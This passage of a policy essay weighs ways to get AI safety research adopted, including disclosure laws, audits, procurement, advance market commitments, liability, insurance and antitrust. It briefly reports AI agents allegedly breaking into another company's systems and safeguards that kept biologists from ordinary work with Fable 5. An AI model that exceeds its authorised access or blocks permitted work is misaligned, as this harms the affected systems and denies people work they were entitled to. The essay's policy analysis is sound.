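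In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to leaving such decisions to Amodei. He agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead has an interest in a slowdown that would also hold back its rivals. Karpf doubted that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

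The race model supports some of this suspicion. When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, so Anthropic's caution is roughly what the model predicts for a leading company. Amodei believes that a company can do more to improve its rivals' practices when it is ahead, but he also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If a rival caught up, he would face the same choice with much more to lose, and his successor might not share his views.

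## Policies that could get safety results used

Publicly funded research can make a safeguard better or cheaper, but a developer still has to decide to use it. Governments can influence that decision by requiring the safeguard, paying for it, holding companies liable for harm they could have prevented, or running the safer systems themselves. They have tried all of these in other industries, where the evidence is much better than it is for AI so far.

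### Sulphur dioxide: regulation and research compared

Coal-fired power stations release sulphur dioxide, which irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. A power company gains very little by removing it, because most of the damage happens to other people. The usual remedy is a scrubber, which brings the exhaust gas into contact with a material such as wet limestone that absorbs the sulphur dioxide. London had power stations with scrubbers as early as 1926, and American government agencies were paying for research on scrubbers by the 1950s. Yet in 1971 only three commercial scrubbers were operating at American power stations.

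Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, used two sets of American patents to investigate what drove invention in sulphur dioxide control. The broader set had 2,681 patents from 1887 to 1997, in the categories that the government's patent examiner searched. The narrower set had 1,237 patents from 1975 onwards, found by searching titles and abstracts. Before 1970, inventors filed no more than four relevant patents a year. In 1970 Congress ordered national limits on sulphur dioxide, and the number never fell below 76 a year after that.

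They then calculated how much of the variation in patents each kind of government action could account for. New laws and standards, and a failed 1987 bill that inventors had expected to pass, accounted for 39% of the variation in the broad collection and 64% in the narrower one. Public research spending accounted for 4% in the broad collection and a negligible amount in the narrower one.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to research. Taylor and colleagues chose the years in which each law was likely to affect inventors, which makes a good fit easier to achieve, but the spending figures were not adjusted in this way. Much of what public research contributed also doesn't show up in patents. In 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency funded three prototype scrubbers at a power station, which were crucial to the design that most of the world now uses. When power companies challenged the new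 standards in court, arguing that scrubbers were unproven, the agency increased its research to show that they worked. This research made the standards easier to defend, and the standards gave companies a reason to use the results.

Using scrubbers then made them cheaper, because it taught companies lessons that they mostly could not have learned from laboratory research alone. Early scrubbers clogged so badly that crews sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. Power companies began to hire chemical engineers and train specialist operators. In data from 88 power stations, the cost of running and maintaining scrubbers fell by 17% each time the total electricity generated with them doubled. The cost of building a standard scrubber halved over twenty years.

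Taylor and colleagues warned against an "RD&D and wait" policy, in which government pays for research, development and demonstration but requires no improvement until the technology is mature. This is like applying the last part of Bush's argument to a product that nobody wants to buy.

Rules can also send researchers in the wrong direction. A strict standard in 1979 led inventors to give up on cleaning coal before burning it, which removed less than 30% of the sulphur, and to work on better scrubbers. Some developed a cheaper "dry" type because they expected Congress to require it at older plants. But the law Congress passed in 1990 let companies trade permits and choose how to reduce their emissions. Most switched to low-sulphur coal, and the expected market for dry scrubbers disappeared.

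The economist David Popp took a less favorable view of the early mandates. In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, he found that inventions from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run, but found little evidence that they helped scrubbers remove more pollution. A plant that already met the standard had no reason to buy a scrubber that exceeded it. Taylor and colleagues note that the best scrubbers were already removing 95% of the sulphur dioxide by 1989. The two studies agree that a mandate made the technology cheaper, and it would be a considerable achievement to do the same for an AI safeguard.

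Measurement is the main obstacle to copying this policy for AI. An instrument in a chimney can measure sulphur dioxide, so a regulator can set a limit and let companies decide how to meet it. A comparable AI rule might limit how often skilled testers can get past a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. But there is no agreed unit for a model's tendency to deceive its users, and a company could train its model to do well on whatever test the regulator chose. Such rules are therefore practical for some safeguards against misuse but premature for most alignment research.

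### What the AI laws require

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable AI models. These laws mainly repair the third part of Bush's arrangement, the shared stock of knowledge, by making developers disclose more.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The text of the law, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires these companies to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in one of several specified ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. With each new model, the companies must summarise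 their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

The law lets companies choose their own safeguards. A framework has to describe the company's approach to industry best practice, for example, but a company could describe a modest approach and still comply. The company must then follow its framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but only until the company changes it. It may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

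The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of a serious safeguard. The law's provisions on secrecy may be more useful. Companies can redact trade secrets and security information, but they have to describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An investigator could later compare the two versions, as METR did at Anthropic's invitation.

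*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened California's bill after lobbying by the technology industry and removed provisions on liability. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December after negotiating changes that dropped this ban and brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

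The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Most leading developers signed the code's safety chapter, but Meta refused. Signatories must evaluate their models with methods that are at least "state-of-the-art" and, in many cases, bring in independent evaluators. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

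| | Main disclosures | Must a developer use the best available method? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public framework; summary of risks with each model; incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | No. It must follow its own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | No |
| EU code of practice | Framework and detailed model reports to the EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary | For testing, it must match the state of the art. For safeguards, it must reduce risk to an acceptable level by methods it chooses |

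Legislators can reasonably start with disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

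Disclosure might also persuade companies to use better safeguards, but the best-known evidence for this has not held up well. In a 2003 study, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that restaurants in Los Angeles became cleaner after the county made them display hygiene grades, and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. Daniel Ho and two colleagues re-examined the case in 2019 and found no convincing effect on illness. Restaurant grades also have an advantage over AI reports because the diners who read them are the people at risk. A customer who reads that an AI model has a weak filter against biological weapons may prefer that model because it blocks fewer questions.

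California has two new laws on AI auditors, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Under one, the state will approve auditors whom developers may choose to hire. The other will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither sets a standard that a model must meet before release. In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory independent checks. Legislators introduced further bills in December, but Congress could override them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal law, not yet introduced, that would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years.

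### The White House Accord

Federal policy still relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the president of OpenAI and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns xAI). The companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The accord left open the possibility of making these steps law later.

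The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the White House in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company must have an internal safety team, an outside auditor, and a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

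Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no means of enforcing it. The accord might still have some effect, because a developer that wants to be careful, but only if its rivals are too, can now see them make the same commitment in public. But a public promise does not remove the profit a developer could make by weakening a safeguard that its rivals keep.

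Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally picked and paid the firms that checked their pollution, and those firms often reported readings just inside the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

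Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors, much as the ordinary Gujarat factories did. A government could fix this cheaply by assigning the auditors itself and collecting the fee from the companies. But even an honest auditor needs a standard to judge a company against, and for now each company writes its own.

### Buying safeguards: procurement, prizes and advance commitments

A government can also make safeguards profitable by paying for them, most directly by refusing to buy AI systems that lack them. In the mid-1980s the US government's purchasing agency ordered about 5,000 Ford cars with driver's airbags, when hardly any cars on the market had them. The order gave Ford a reason to build airbags and everyone some experience of how they performed, although a federal safety rule later did much more to put them in ordinary cars.

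Procurement is a weaker tool for AI, because a developer with hundreds of millions of customers can make a special version for the government and leave the ordinary one unchanged. The government may also want fewer restrictions than the developer does. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department fell out because the company would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Purchasing conditions work best for qualities that the government and other customers both want, such as agents' resistance to prompt injection.

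Prizes pay only for success and leave the method to the competitors, which suits problems where a judge can recognise a solution. In August 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency finished a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software, and awarded $8.5 million to the top three teams. It had the finalists release their systems as free software, and set aside a further $1.4 million for teams that got their systems into use on software that important services depend on. The $1.4 million is the part most relevant to AI safety, because it rewards use as well as invention, while most research prizes stop once somebody has a working prototype.

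An advance market commitment offers a larger and more predictable reward. Before companies invest in making a product, donors promise to buy it at a set price. The promise addresses a problem economists call hold-up. Once a company has built a vaccine factory, a buyer can insist on a price that barely covers the cost of making each dose. The company foresees this and builds a smaller factory, or none.

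In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) reviewed the first large attempt at such a commitment, which they helped design. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Companies competed for ten-year contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose. A company that promised to supply a given share of the 200 million doses needed each year earned the same share of the fund, paid as an extra amount on its first sales. GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year, or 15%, which entitled each to $225 million.

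The donors tied the money to capacity because, if they had only subsidized each dose, a single supplier with a small factory could have slowly collected the whole fund without ever making enough vaccine.

By 2016 the programme was distributing more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives, but acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. A vaccine for rich countries already existed, and versions for poorer countries were in late trials. They made a rough comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international organisation bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Coverage in poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. If pneumococcal coverage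 had grown at the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the vaccine.

One comparison between two diseases is weak evidence, and *Unjournal Evals*, an outside evaluation of the study, called for further checks on its estimates. Critics also said that $3.50 was too much. The companies later continued at $2.90, so at least one of them would probably have accepted less at the start. Kremer and colleagues replied that if the price had been too low to attract any supplier, the loss of life would have far outweighed any savings for the donors. By their calculation, $3.50 was better than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse.

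A government could promise an annual payment to any AI developer whose models ran a safeguard that passed an agreed test. The payment would need to be slightly more than the safeguard cost the developer, which could be a small fraction of what the public gained. One promising use is to reward safeguards that survive attempts to remove them from open-weight models. A company that gives its model away has few ways to recover the cost of such safeguards, and testers can check them by trying to remove them.

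A government's promise to pay for AI safeguards would be harder to write than the one for vaccines. A clinical trial shows fairly clearly whether a vaccine works, but a test of a safeguard is less conclusive because people who attack AI models will study the safeguard and look for ways round it. The government would also pay some developers for what they would have done anyway, and voters may dislike subsidising very rich companies. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds that the best contract depends heavily on how close the product is to completion. For a safeguard that already works in the laboratory, the payment should depend on how widely companies use it. For one that nobody has invented yet, a government can promise a large reward and owe nothing if nobody succeeds, but politicians may not care much about a reward that falls due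 after they leave office.

Private investors can help turn research into a product too. AISI's Alignment Project offers researchers grants and also venture capital from private funders "to accelerate commercial alignment solutions". This could help a scientist who has a useful method but doesn't want to work for a developer. Gray Swan, the start-up that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon, shows that such a company can find customers. But investors need a return, so they will favour tools that businesses already want to buy, which means venture capital helps most where Bush's faith in commercial incentives was already reasonable.

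### Liability and insurance

Courts can make a company pay for harm to people who are not its customers, which gives it a reason to adopt safeguards that protect them. They can also hold a company liable for not using a safety measure, even if few others in its industry use it. In March 1928, two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) an American appeals court still held the owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry might have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

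Published safety research can also help people harmed by AI hold developers responsible, a use that Bush did not mention. If a university has shown that a cheap filter prevents a certain kind of harm, an injured person can point to the paper and ask why the company did not use the filter. The more open and practical the research is, the harder it is for a developer to say that it could not have prevented the harm.

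No court has yet settled how such reasoning applies to AI agents. OpenAI faces a class action in California because its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Duball, the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws applied to harm from chatbots. This uncertainty can make a company more careful in general, but it does little to help it choose safeguards.

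Under California's new audit law, as Moses describes it, a court may treat an approved audit as relevant to whether a company is liable, but not as conclusive. Passing an audit can therefore help a developer defend itself, which could encourage companies to use new research if auditors keep their standards up to date. If auditors compete for business by being lenient, careless companies would also be able to use an audit in their defense.

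Insurers sometimes enforce safety better than courts, because they act before an accident. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866 when boiler explosions were common, insured boilers only after its inspectors had examined them. It had a strong incentive to learn which designs failed and to make its customers replace them. An insurer of AI companies could similarly charge less to a developer that used a proven safeguard.

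Insurers set prices from past claims, and there are almost none for AI disasters. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers are most likely to cover frequent, limited losses, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files, and to avoid the rare catastrophes that worry safety researchers most.

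In the American nuclear industry, every operator has a financial interest in the safety of the others. The law requires each plant to carry private insurance, and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident at any plant costs more than that insurance covers. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and the industry's own insurer came to use the institute's ratings when setting premiums. A few large AI developers could run a similar arrangement. The weakness of the nuclear model is that the law also limits the industry's total liability, so the public would bear the remaining cost of the very worst accident.

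### Government as tester and user

Bush's plan made government both the funder and the user of military research. Government plays both roles in AI safety on a small scale, through the institutes that test models, although these mostly rely on AI companies' cooperation.

AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its closest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre assess early versions of their models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic reached agreements with the centre in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute.

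These institutes give governments people who understand the newest research, which any regulator would need. They can also produce tools that companies adopt to save work. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, its software for testing models, free to everyone, and outside evaluators including METR have adopted it.

Neither institute can order a developer to fix a fault or delay a release. Their access depends on agreements that a company could decline to renew, so they have some reason to avoid annoying the companies. The public often can't tell what the institutes found. In September 2026 a coalition led by the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked Trump to publish the confidential voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews leading models. Some secrecy is sensible when the tests concern weapons, but other companies can learn little about good practice from a framework they can't read.

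A law could give a testing institute a right of access and let it delay a release while a company repaired a serious fault. That would fix the imbalance, but companies would share information less easily than they do under voluntary testing. A company that talks freely about its problems with a helpful outsider may consult its lawyers before talking to a regulator.

Governments can also use safety research in their own systems. A defence ministry that employs thousands of AI agents needs to know that they will follow orders and resist hostile instructions. It can pay for a way to monitor them and require its staff to use it, as the Navy could with a new countermeasure to radar. Suppliers may later sell the same method to banks and hospitals. Government use is the part of AI safety closest to Bush's military exception, but it covers only the government's own agents.

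### Sharing between competitors

Developers hold much of the best safety knowledge, and it could spread faster if they shared it with one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum for this purpose in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities. If one company discovers a jailbreak that works on every model, the others can block it before attackers learn of it.

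American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to produce less or raise prices. Companies that share jailbreaks with each other are unlikely to break that law, but an agreement to postpone training new models looks much more like an agreement to produce less. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting slowing AI. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work didn't have to wait for one.

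Altman is right about much of this. Since 1984, American law has required courts to judge joint research ventures by their overall effect on competition, and has let companies that register a venture avoid the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can usually claim. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be enough for companies that want to compare safety tests, but it would probably not protect an agreement to pause.

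The car industry shows why officials should be careful with a broad antitrust waiver. From the 1950s, American carmakers had an agreement to share patents on devices that reduced exhaust fumes. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using it to stop any one company from installing such devices before the others. The companies settled without admitting guilt. If AI developers could agree privately on which safeguards were reasonable, they might also agree to leave out the expensive ones. A waiver would be safer if it covered only named subjects, let officials attend the meetings, and required the companies to publish any standard they agreed on.

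### Conditions on public money

A government that pays for research can require that everyone be allowed to use it. When the human genome was being sequenced, the company Celera sequenced some genes before the public project did and restricted their use for up to two years. Heidi Williams's *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) found that those genes led to about 20% to 30% less later research and product development than genes that had been public from the start. It therefore seems well worth requiring publicly funded researchers to publish their safety methods and code under an open licence. This would remove legal and practical obstacles to use, but it wouldn't help if a developer's main objection is the cost of running the safeguard.

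Governments could also require companies to disclose information in exchange for public support. For example, a developer that used a public supercomputer might have to publish its safety test results, including unfavorable ones. California may soon have a chance to try this. Under SB 53, once the state sets money aside, a group is to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for safe and beneficial AI research, and report by 1 January 2027.

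Disclosure conditions on public funding are only as strong as a company's need for the money. The largest developers have far more computing power than any public cluster, so a disclosure rule for cluster users would bind mainly universities and start-ups, which usually publish more anyway. Large companies want other things from governments, including defence contracts, land for data centres and quick connections to the electricity grid. Officials could attach disclosure conditions to these instead, with a much better chance of learning something new.

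### The case against mandates

Compulsory safeguards have drawbacks that supporters tend to underrate. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States* (Stewart, 2010), a review of earlier research, sets out the standard economic argument that complying with rules diverts companies' money from other uses, including research. A developer's safety team could end up documenting old methods for a regulator instead of finding better ones.

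Rules may also keep companies using a method that researchers are about to replace. Suppose a government had required every developer in early 2025 to use the best available weapons filter, which examined questions and answers separately. Within a year Anthropic had a filter that found more attacks and used a small fraction of the computing power, but the law would have forbidden companies to switch until officials revised it. A rule that requires a result instead of a method avoids this problem, but only if someone can measure the result. Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability, so a law that set minimum scores on them could have rewarded developers for training larger models.

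Large companies can afford to comply with rules that small ones can't. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million and 0.04% of one that earns $50 billion. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues found that Europe's data protection law drove about a third of the available apps out of the Google Play store and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps may have had little value, but the established companies survived.

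Most of California's SB 53 applies only to large companies. That leaves a gap, which the legislature acknowledged in the law by saying that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would be more logical than one based on revenue, but small companies would have to pay for tests to find out whether their models exceed it.

The last drawback is delay. When safeguards block useful answers or hold back a model, it is often impossible to identify the people harmed, such as patients whose drug arrives a year later. On a smaller scale, biologists could not use Fable 5 for ordinary work in the summer of 2026. Officials can expect blame for approving a dangerous model but very little for delaying a useful one, so they will tend to be too cautious. Strict rules in one country may also push customers towards another country's open-weight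 models, which have fewer safeguards.

These objections are strongest against rules that prescribe a method and rules for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. They are weaker against requirements to report incidents, protect a model from theft, or run a cheap filter that several companies already use. Taylor and colleagues recommended standards that let companies choose the technology, are strict enough to force some invention, and are reviewed perhaps every five years. AI standards would need review much sooner. A legislature could set the general duty and let a specialist agency revise the tests every few months, provided the agency paid well enough to keep staff whom developers would like to hire.
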